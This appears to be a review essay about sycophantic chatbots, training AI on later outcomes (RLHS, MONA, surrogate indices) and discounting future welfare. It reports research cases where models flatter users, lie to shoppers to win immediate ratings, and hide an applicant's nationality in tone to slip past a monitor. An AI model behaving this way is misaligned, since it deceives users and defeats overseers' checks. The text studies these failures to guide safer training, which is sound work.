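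Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep, so the experiment tested situations where harm was most likely.

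Participants who talked to the sycophantic version felt better afterward and found the conversations more helpful than those who talked to the neutral one. However, they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

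That result is somewhat uncertain because Ibrahim and colleagues had registered social satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure. The group without a chatbot did not fill in the surveys that measured it, so the sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it. The researchers found no difference in how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them, or their emotional well-being. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. This seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, though the two teams asked different questions and used different comparison chatbots.

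Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled, and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic style got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third or so expected if all three had been equally attractive. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another style to say that they chose it for the most useful advice. People can apparently distinguish a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to from one that gives good advice, but a single choice or thumbs-up records only which chatbot they preferred.

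### When approval and benefit agree

Developers might learn more by asking users what helped them than by asking what they liked. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, helpfulness ratings matched the well-being results better than likeability ratings did. People liked the warm versions more than the cold ones but found them no more helpful, and well-being didn't differ either. They rated conversations about policy 4 points more helpful than personal ones, and the policy conversations also left them in slightly better emotional health. But these are only two comparisons, and some participants found sycophantic conversations more helpful, which suggests that flattery can raise helpfulness ratings too.

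Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, found a case in which general approval and expected benefit agreed. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, ranked replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, without knowing who or what had written each reply. They placed answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and the gap widened when they ranked by likely long-term benefit. The raters were only predicting that benefit, since nobody checked whether the people who asked for help became more disciplined.

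In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had AI polish both the human and the GPT-4o replies. Raters who were asked to pick the best reply overall favoured the polished human ones, while those thinking about long-term benefit favoured the polished GPT-4o ones. A developer can therefore get a different ranking from the same people just by changing the question.

De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness and continued to do so over a week of use. Someone who feels less lonely after a conversation and rates it highly is reporting a real benefit. The effect of heavier use is less clear. In a four-week randomised experiment with nearly a thousand people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and to spend less time with other people. But participants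 chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

Following a chatbot's advice is also a kind of approval, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), participants talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and reported following its advice. Sharma and colleagues note in their review of this work that the study found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

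Personalising a chatbot did not change how much people regretted their decisions in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a survey-based profile for another, and no personal information for the third. Personalisation also did not change how close people felt to the chatbot, how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted, or how much they regretted what they had shared. All three groups rated the chatbot as more useful as the days went by.

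After five days, the groups with conversation summaries or no personal information were less comfortable asking other people for advice than at the start. The group with survey profiles stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Because every participant used a chatbot, Akbulut and colleagues can't tell whether people would have changed without one. They also took their last measurements right after the fifth conversation, too early for most bad advice to have caused regret.

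### Alignment myopia

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, draw on much of this research to criticise how developers train AI systems. They use the term "alignment myopia" for a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment, with too little attention to what happens to them later. They argue that this threatens people's thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being, and sense of identity and agency.

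The experiments support the premise that ratings in the moment miss later changes, since the appeal of warm chatbots faded while people's attachment to them grew. The evidence on relationships is weaker. An exploratory measure showed one small drop in satisfaction, and there was no sign that people saw less of each other. In the best experiments, warm or sycophantic chatbots made no difference to emotional well-being on average over three or four weeks. Those results count against a general claim of rapid harm, although Denton and colleagues mostly describe risks that build up over longer periods. They also cite research in which AI companions helped people.

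None of these experiments tested thinking skills, which matter most to the student with the essay. For evidence on those skills, Denton and colleagues rely on other research, including a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually declined after an initial gain in productivity. They also warn of damage to whole societies, such as weaker norms of reciprocity. Experiments on separate individuals can't detect such damage.

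Denton and colleagues' criticism of training also requires evidence that training on ratings produces the behaviour tested in the experiments. The experiments did not show this, because they changed how a chatbot behaved and measured the effect on people. Kirk and colleagues did find that relationship-seeking increased by about 1 point a year, on a ten-point scale, across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. That fits the criticism, but companies might also have made their models warmer on purpose. OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 is more direct evidence for the criticism. Denton and colleagues say that training is not the only cause of the risks they describe.

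Continued use would also be a poor replacement for ratings. Recommendation platforms that tried to look beyond clicks often measured long-term value by whether users came back. After a month, people who had used a warm chatbot were keener to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one, by about 6 points out of 100, but they were no better off. A developer who trained chatbots to increase return visits would still have favoured the warm versions.

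### The charge of paternalism

Someone who trains an assistant to serve people's later welfare has to decide what is good for them, and may get it wrong. Most of the people who tried three styles of chatbot picked the sycophantic one, and it is not obvious that researchers should overrule them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users who approve of disempowering conversations may have a robust desire to defer, and that deferring isn't always bad for them. They also argue that an AI system risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even if it is meant to help them. Denton and colleagues accept that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, and reject training towards a single fixed conception of welfare.

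One reply is to use each person's own standards. Khambatta and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on recommendation algorithms with more than 6,000 people. One algorithm recommended items based on what a person actually preferred, and the other on what that person ideally wanted to prefer. People clicked somewhat less on the recommendations based on their ideals, but felt better off and thought their time was better spent. The researchers did not need their own theory of a good life, because the participants supplied the ideals. However, the benefit was again self-reported, and people's ideals can be mistaken or borrowed from others.

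Another reply is that developers can't avoid influencing people. Every chatbot has some level of warmth, and a company that sets it according to users' first impressions has chosen to give those impressions more weight than how they feel a month later. This argument weakens the case for treating ratings as neutral, but it doesn't show which level the company should choose.

How far a developer may go should depend on how much harm there is to prevent. For someone in an acute crisis, Sharma and colleagues would put immediate safety ahead of empowerment. For most users, the average effects found so far are small or absent, which is a poor basis for refusing their requests. Warning people about possible downsides is easier to justify, though Ibrahim and colleagues say warnings still need testing and expect that developers will mostly have to change the models themselves. An assistant could also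 ask the student once whether they want to practise writing or just need the essay finished, so that they at least consider next year as well as tomorrow's deadline.

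## Training and measuring on later outcomes

If ratings in the moment miss what happens to people afterwards, developers could collect the ratings later. The student would rate the assistant after a year, once they knew whether they could write, and training would favour the answers that received high ratings. But developers can't wait a year to see how each answer turns out, and it would be wrong to give thousands of students bad advice to learn from their regrets. Researchers have tried to avoid the wait by simulating the consequences of advice, or by using early measurements to forecast later outcomes.

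### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It uses hindsight feedback, a judgement that an evaluator gives after seeing real or simulated consequences. Their main test case is a chatbot in an online shop, which they train in these steps:

1. A shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about three models. The chatbot can see every feature of each model, but the shopper can't.
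2. The shopper buys one of the televisions or leaves without one.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the consequence. For example, the shopper finds out that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator who knows about both the conversation and the consequence compares it with another conversation and picks the better one.
5. The comparisons train the chatbot, as in ordinary RLHF.

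A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the shopper, the consequence and the evaluator, and no people took part in the training. The model produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots in the usual way, with an evaluator that judged the conversation before seeing the consequence.

They score each shopper's result with a measure they call true utility. A shopper who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. If the shopper buys a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who pays $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 gets 0.67.

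Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper leaves with a utility of 0. A dishonest chatbot claims the cheapest one has it, so the shopper buys it, expecting a utility of 1 but getting −1. If the evaluator rates the conversation straight away, the rating reflects the expected 1, and training favours the lie. The chatbot can raise this rating by distorting the forecast it depends on, even though the outcome gets worse. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares −1 with 0, so training favours the honest answer.

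Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two estimates of the same utility. The foresight value averages utility over the situations the person believes they might be in, and the conversation has influenced those beliefs. The hindsight value averages it over the world model's predictions. Using the hindsight value removes the gain from lying only if the world model makes its predictions independently of what the chatbot said. If its prompt included the claim about 8K resolution, it might simulate a delighted owner, and the chatbot would again gain from lying. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The simulated outcome still depends on what the shopper bought, as it should.

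The world model can also be wrong. If it predicted that a good television would break, the chatbot would learn to steer people away from it. But the chatbot couldn't increase its reward by making the prediction worse. In one test, Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with Llama-2-7B, the much smaller model they were training. Average utility for simulated shoppers fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, while a chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71.

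They also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the evaluator sees N steps of consequences. What happens after that can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, total utility can't exceed 10, and 50 steps of hindsight leave an error of less than 0.05. With γ at 0.99, total utility can reach 100, and the same 50 steps leave a possible error of about 60. Hindsight therefore has to extend much further for people who care about the distant future.

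### The study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with ordinary feedback and one trained with hindsight, on 200 people recruited online. They gave each participant one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half the participants used each chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret.

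| Average result | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good, with a tiny advantage for the one that left people worse off. The other three differences are large and statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each).

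However, the "later" outcome in this study was whether a product met a stated requirement, which the researchers had chosen for the participants. Participants found out right after their decision, so the study does not test welfare over years. It is good evidence that hindsight training can discourage a chatbot from making false claims that the buyer will soon discover. The benefit may extend beyond shopping. After training on shopping alone, the hindsight version scored an average of 50% on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 44% for the original model and 43% for the version trained on immediate ratings.

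The student's essay is harder to simulate. A world model can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would have to predict how much the student will practise elsewhere, how quickly their writing will suffer and when that will matter. If it had learned mostly from accounts of students who were glad to meet their deadlines, it might simulate a year in which nothing went wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

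### Trusting an overseer's foresight instead

Training on outcomes has a danger of its own, because a system may find ways to make outcomes look good that nobody notices. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose judging actions by their prospects instead. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Rather than the whole discounted sum of rewards, MONA trains a system to maximise only

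rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system optimises one step ahead, as if its discount factor were 0. It can still learn to do things that pay off much later, provided the overseer expects them to pay off. The overseer can spend as long as they like on the estimate, and may even run a research project, but must not base it on what actually happened after the system acted.

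In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

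With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, an applicant's income exceeded her expenses by only $355 a year. The model praised her low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English. With MONA, the model got about the best score possible without using nationality. The later decision no longer affected the reward for rewriting, so the model had nothing to gain from a hidden message.

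Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the approval with a simulated outcome. A model that stayed fixed during training read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the reward for the rewriting step. The model they were training began to hide nationality in its tone again. They cite this as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and argue that foresight feedback will be safer for future superhuman systems.

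The same weakness could affect the shop, because the simulated shopper reads the chatbot's advice before deciding what to buy. Keeping the advice out of the world model's prompt stops the chatbot from lying about the outcome, but it can still learn which phrases lead shoppers to choices that the world model overrates. This problem gets worse as systems get better at finding such phrases.

MONA, however, wouldn't stop the lie about the television, because a false answer that wins immediate approval takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't prevent such cases, including sycophancy. They prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. Such a system would also miss some good plans that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. When the Go program AlphaGo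 beat the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and consider closer monitoring a better response.

Hindsight simulation depends on the world model to predict what will happen and the evaluator to judge it fairly, while MONA depends on the overseer to foresee which actions will turn out well. If an overseer wrongly believed that students who have an assistant write their essays would spend the time on something better, MONA would train the assistant to write essays. Users' later regret would not correct the overseer unless someone studied those users. Both overseers and people who build world models therefore need evidence about how short-term changes affect people's lives.

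### The surrogate index

Economists and medical researchers have long faced this problem. They use surrogates, which are short-run measurements, to estimate long-run effects. For example, a cancer trial meant to extend lives may measure tumour size. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one forecast.

Their method uses two sets of data. In a short experiment, researchers give some people a treatment, such as an AI assistant, and record the surrogates, S, for everyone. They don't observe the long-term outcome, Y. A second set of data covers other people for whom they know both S and Y, but not who received the treatment. Both sets can include background characteristics, X, such as age. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome of people with given surrogates and background:

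index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers estimate the index from the second set of data and use it to predict the missing outcome for each person in the experiment. The forecast effect is the average prediction for people who received the treatment minus the average for those who didn't. If the relationship is linear, this is the same as multiplying the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight in the index and adding the results.

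The forecast equals the true average effect under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same background, who receives the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Researchers can ensure this by assigning the treatment at random.
- Surrogacy: once the surrogates and background are known, knowing whether someone received the treatment doesn't help to predict their long-term outcome. The treatment must therefore have no effect that bypasses the surrogates.
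- Comparability: people with the same surrogates and background have the same long-term outcomes, on average, in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't test the assumptions with these two sets of data, because they never see the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same person. Comparability is especially doubtful for AI assistants if the older data come from people who never had one. For future generations, the second set of data doesn't exist, because nobody has observed the outcomes of people who are not yet born.

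### When the surrogate improves and people do worse

Suppose an assistant that writes essays raises students' satisfaction by 0.3 units. In data from earlier students, each unit of satisfaction predicted 0.5 units of later welfare. The forecast is

0.3 × 0.5 = +0.15

But the students who use the assistant also practise less, and this lowers their later welfare by 0.25 whatever their satisfaction. The true effect is

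0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10

The experiment would show a clear improvement, and a larger experiment would make the developer more confident that the forecast was positive without making the forecast more accurate. Denton and colleagues point to research suggesting that AI can give people a false sense of competence while weakening their understanding, so satisfaction could well rise while skill falls.

Adding more surrogates can help. If the developer also records practice, finds that it falls by one hour a week, and knows that each hour predicts 0.25 units of later welfare, the forecast becomes −0.10, provided the weight on satisfaction doesn't change. This correction requires the developer to think of measuring practice in the first place. Athey and colleagues give a similar example in which a researcher uses clicks to predict the purchases an advertisement will generate. Clicks predict purchases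 well for informative advertisements but not for clickbait, and adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error.

A developer can also assume a limit on the direct effect that the estimate might miss. If the direct effect can't exceed 0.25 in either direction, the true effect in this example lies between −0.10 and +0.40. Athey and colleagues derive more general bounds of this kind. They also show that without such a limit, and if the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

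A medical trial from the 1980s shows how badly a sensible surrogate can fail. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, but that nobody knew whether suppressing them with drugs would save lives. The trial compared such drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the medical digest Journal Watch.

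The surrogate improved, but more than twice as many people died. Arrhythmia caused about two-thirds of the deaths, so the count of extra heartbeats evidently missed some way the drugs disturbed the heart. Doctors discovered this only because the trial also counted deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of later evidence, warns against extending the trial's results to patients with other heart conditions, whom it did not study. Evidence that a surrogate fails, like evidence that it works, comes from a particular population.

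Forecasts can also fail when the treatment has no direct effect. Students with plenty of free time might enjoy an assistant more and also do better later, because they have time to study. Satisfaction would then predict later welfare without causing much of it, so raising satisfaction would improve welfare less than the index predicted. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a more extreme case on online platforms. Suppose that 80 of a platform's 100 subscribers are loyal, and a change makes each of them spend an extra hour a week there. The other 20, who were thinking of leaving, each spend half an hour less, and two of them cancel. Average use rises by 0.7 hours even though the platform loses subscribers. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) attempts to forecast long-term effects despite hidden common causes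 of this kind.

### How well surrogates have worked

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for California welfare recipients, using nine years of follow-up data. In Riverside County, the programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. To see whether they could predict this effect early, they set aside the later Riverside data and built an index from 13,725 people in three other places. With six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments as surrogates, the index predicted an increase of 6.1 points. Averaging the effect on employment over those six quarters gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the benefit later faded.

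That is an impressive result, but it took six quarters of data, which are themselves a sixth of the nine years being averaged. With only one quarter of data, the forecast was 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of surrogates that have predicted the effects of many similar programmes. Adding the job-training index to such a library would have required waiting nine years for the results.

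Online platforms can check their forecasts much sooner. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied experiments in which Netflix randomly assigned members to different recommendation algorithms, including 1,098 new versions in total. They used the first 14 days of a daily measure to forecast its 63-day average. The forecast led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual result about 95% of the time.

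This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The forecasts showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, which implies disagreement in at least 7.5%, so the 95% can only be approximate. The versions that Netflix would have launched are more informative. Of those that looked good enough to launch after two weeks, 79% also did after two months. The forecast identified 65% of the versions that the two-month results would have supported. None of the versions it favored launching turned out to be significantly harmful on the 63-day measure.

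Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week experiments are worth using even though they miss a third of the good versions, because they let a company test far more ideas. They calculate that running about 53% more experiments would make up for the loss. This makes sense for a company choosing between recommendation algorithms, but for an assistant that might harm people, the severity of a mistake matters more than the number of ideas tested. Two months is also a short time for someone to lose a skill.

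Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point in the same direction. They also found it hard to beat the simplest forecast, which takes the short-run effect on a measure as a guide to the long-run effect on the same measure. The known exceptions include changes to the quality of content:

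| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped using some quality signals, such as those against clickbait, for some users | Higher activity after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Higher watch time after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on the site | More time on the site after a year |

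The experts suspected that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, since reversals make interesting stories. But companies' records may contain too few of them, because platforms tend to stop experiments with obviously bad results early and so have less evidence about how bad effects develop.

Surrogates also tend to work only for changes like those from which the company learned them. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), which concerns forecasts from a company's past experiments, lists comparability among the assumptions behind the surrogate index. One of the experts described how a company could break this assumption. If people who were active after 7 days in past experiments tended to be active after 60, a team could send everyone a notification every 7 days. This would raise activity at 7 days without the interest that used to keep people active at 60. An assistant trained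 to raise a surrogate such as satisfaction could similarly raise it without improving the later outcome.

### What platforms mean by the long term

When platforms talk about long-term value, they usually mean value to themselves. Sigerson and colleagues' standard problem is how a change affects the number of daily users six months later, and they say chatbot developers may face a similar problem. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the outcome is revenue over 18 months. A surrogate index recovered the effect on that revenue after about one month, which is useful to a business but doesn't measure whether its customers were better off.

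Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, carries some information about welfare. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, people at first worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually lost confidence and returned less often. Measuring retention would have exposed a harm that a count of searches would have missed. But this works only if people notice that a service is serving them poorly and can manage without it. A student who has never learned to write needs an AI assistant more each year, so a retention measure would count the student's lost practice as a success.

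The forecasting methods don't require this choice of outcome. A developer could randomly give some students an assistant that coaches and others one that writes, then test a year later how well they write on their own. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking surrogates. However, the developer will probably update both assistants several times during the year, so the result will apply to a series of versions rather than the current one. The students will also have to keep using the assistant they were given, and those who leave may be the ones it served worst. The developer would still learn whether students had lost any skill, and whether an early measurement such as hours of practice could have predicted the loss.

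## How much weight future generations should get

People who will be alive in 2150 can't give ratings, make choices or take part in experiments today, so a developer can't test them the way they could test students' writing after a year. Any weight that an AI system gives to future people's welfare has to come from what living people think about them or from the designer's decision.

A designer can decide how much weight future generations get without noticing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If each step is a year, helping one person today counts for as much as giving the same help to about 23,000 people a thousand years from now. With γ at 0.999, it counts for as much as helping about three of them. Engineers often choose γ to make training faster or more stable, and either value could look reasonable to them. Setting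 γ to 1, as developers usually do in RLHF, doesn't help future people either, because the episode normally ends with the answer.

### The Ramsey rule

Governments face the same choice when they decide how much to spend on flood defences or on storing nuclear waste. Their economists use a discount rate, r, and divide a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)ᵗ. At a rate of 1%, a government would pay at most about $370 million today to prevent a loss of $1 billion in 100 years. That limit falls to about $52 million at 3% and $7.6 million at 5%.

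In 1928, the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published a theory of how much a country should save. Economists draw from it what they call the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of average consumption, and δ is pure time preference, which means counting welfare for less only because it comes later. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

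A government could therefore set δ at 0, giving every generation's welfare equal weight, and still discount money. With η at 1.5 and consumption growth of 2% a year, it would discount dollars at 3% a year. If it expected consumption to shrink by 1% a year instead, the rate would be −1.5%, and losing a dollar in 100 years would matter about as much as losing $4.50 today.

An AI designer has to keep the two parts of the formula separate. If a system's rewards measure money, γ can reflect both δ and growth. If they measure welfare, they already reflect people's wealth, and a designer who based γ on a market interest rate would count growth twice.

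### Stern, Nordhaus and the experts

The best-known dispute over these numbers began with the Stern Review, a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. William Nordhaus, who had built one of the leading economic models of the climate, replied a year later, using a much higher discount rate than Stern's.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of losing $1 billion in 100 years |
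|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 million |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $4.7 million |

Stern would spend over 50 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same loss. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured a carbon tax that started low and rose. When Nordhaus used discounting like Stern's in his own model, the recommended tax was about ten times higher. Pure time preference directly accounts for only about a third of the gap between their discount rates. The rest comes from their different assumptions about growth and about how much less a dollar matters to richer people.

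Stern chose δ on ethical grounds, and made it greater than zero only because humanity might die out. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model would match the returns people get on their investments. If other investments earn 5.5%, he argued, a project that earns 1.4% leaves future people poorer than they could have been. But this holds only if someone makes the better investment and passes on the proceeds. Market returns also reflect the preferences of living people, mostly about their own later lives. Someone's impatience about their own retirement doesn't show how much a stranger in 2150 should count.

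Ramsey himself called pure time preference "ethically indefensible". The philosopher Derek Parfit compared it to caring less about people the further away they live, which few would defend. Even a low rate has large effects over long periods. A Roman who discounted welfare at 1% a year would have considered one death in his own time worse than 400 million deaths today.

The main argument for pure time preference is that without it, morality seems to demand too much of the present. Suppose invested wealth grows by 4% a year. If people save a share s of their income, consumption grows by 4% × s, and Stern's values turn the Ramsey rule into

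4 = 0.1 + 1 × 4s

which gives s = 0.975. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that people would then have to save 97.5% of their income for their descendants, who would be far richer. With Nordhaus's values for δ and η the answer is 31%. Dasgupta's own remedy was to raise η, and with η at 2 and δ still at 0.1% the figure falls to 49%. So the calculation is at least as much an argument for caring about inequality as for discounting welfare.

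Kenneth Arrow, another economist, defended some pure time preference by arguing that people may favour their own generation, just as parents may favour their own children. That could justify giving strangers less weight than family, but it fits poorly with a constant δ, which gives someone born in 3000 less weight than someone born in 2900 even though both are equally strangers to us.

Experts disagree less about the overall discount rate than this history suggests. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts for a paper published in 2018. The median recommended rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. Most of the experts didn't simply apply the Ramsey rule, so many who agreed on 2% had different reasons. A system trained on their recommendations could learn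 2%, but not whether to change it if growth stopped, because some of those reasons depend on growth and others don't.

### Averaging over uncertain rates

Someone who can't decide between 1% and 5% might settle on 3%. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this is the wrong average. What matters is the weight that each rate gives to a future benefit, so the weights are what we should average. With equal chances of 1% and 5%, a benefit in 100 years has an expected weight of

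(0.370 + 0.0076) / 2 = 0.189

If the annual discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a benefit 100 years away has an average weight of about 0.19, the same as if the rate were known to be about 1.7%. At 3%, the average of the two rates, the weight would be only 0.052. Over 300 years, the equivalent rate falls to about 1.2%, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average weight. Over longer periods, it keeps falling towards 1%, the lower of the two rates. The British Treasury's official guidance also uses rates that fall with time, from 3.5% for the first 30 years to 1% after 300.

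Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the same method can give the opposite answer, a rate that rises with time. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.70 at 1% and to $131.50 at 5%. The average is about $67, which is equivalent to a guaranteed return of 4.3%. In 2010, Gollier and Weitzman jointly showed that the two calculations agree once both are adjusted for how much people would need the money in each case. The rate then falls with time, provided that whatever makes returns high or low is long-lasting.

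Weitzman's argument is about uncertainty over facts, such as future returns on investment. If two experts instead disagree about whether a stranger in 2150 matters as much as a neighbour, future measurements are unlikely to settle the question. Averaging their answers is then a compromise between people, which creates another problem.

### When people discount differently

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give an example with two people, Constantine and Patience. They share everything they consume and decide by adding up their discounted benefits. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 per day and Patience has one of 0.8. If they can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, the totals are

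10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5

so they take the 10 units now. If they can have 10 units tomorrow or 15 the day after, the totals are

10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35

so they plan to wait. But when tomorrow comes, they face the first choice again and take the 10 units. Neither of them would ever reverse a plan alone. Together they behave like the people in the gym example, whose individual discounting was hyperbolic. In fact, a group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 discounts in exactly that way.

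Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem doesn't come from adding up benefits. Suppose a group's rule for choosing must be consistent over time and respect unanimity, meaning that it picks one plan over another whenever everyone prefers it. If the members' discount factors differ at all, the rule must follow a single member's preferences and ignore everyone else's, because a consistent rule of this kind can have only one discount factor. Voting doesn't help, because majorities can prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A. Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of them showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

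Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's result depends on a hidden assumption that the group evaluates the future in the same way on every date. If each person's influence can change over time, the group can be consistent without a dictator, but it has to multiply each person's weight by their own discount factor after every step. Tomorrow, Constantine would have a weight of 0.5 and Patience 0.8, so they would still want to wait, as they had planned. After ten days, Patience would have 99% of the influence. The most patient person gradually takes over, and everyone has to keep treating the day they made the plan as the starting point. Friends sharing a fund might accept that, but people born later never agreed to the starting point. Millner and Heal think that evaluating the future afresh on each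 date may describe decisions between generations more realistically.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a similar impossibility for reinforcement learning. The different discount factors can also belong to one person's goals. In his example, an agent chooses at each step between playing, which has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and working, which has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Always playing is worth 1.00, always working is worth 3.00, and playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20. But at the next step, playing once more and then working looks best again, so the agent keeps playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

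Ordinary rewards depend only on the current situation and action, so they can't reflect that the agent has already had its turn to play. Pitis solves this by making rewards depend on the past as well. The system only has to store one extra number per goal or person to track the changing weights that Millner and Heal describe.

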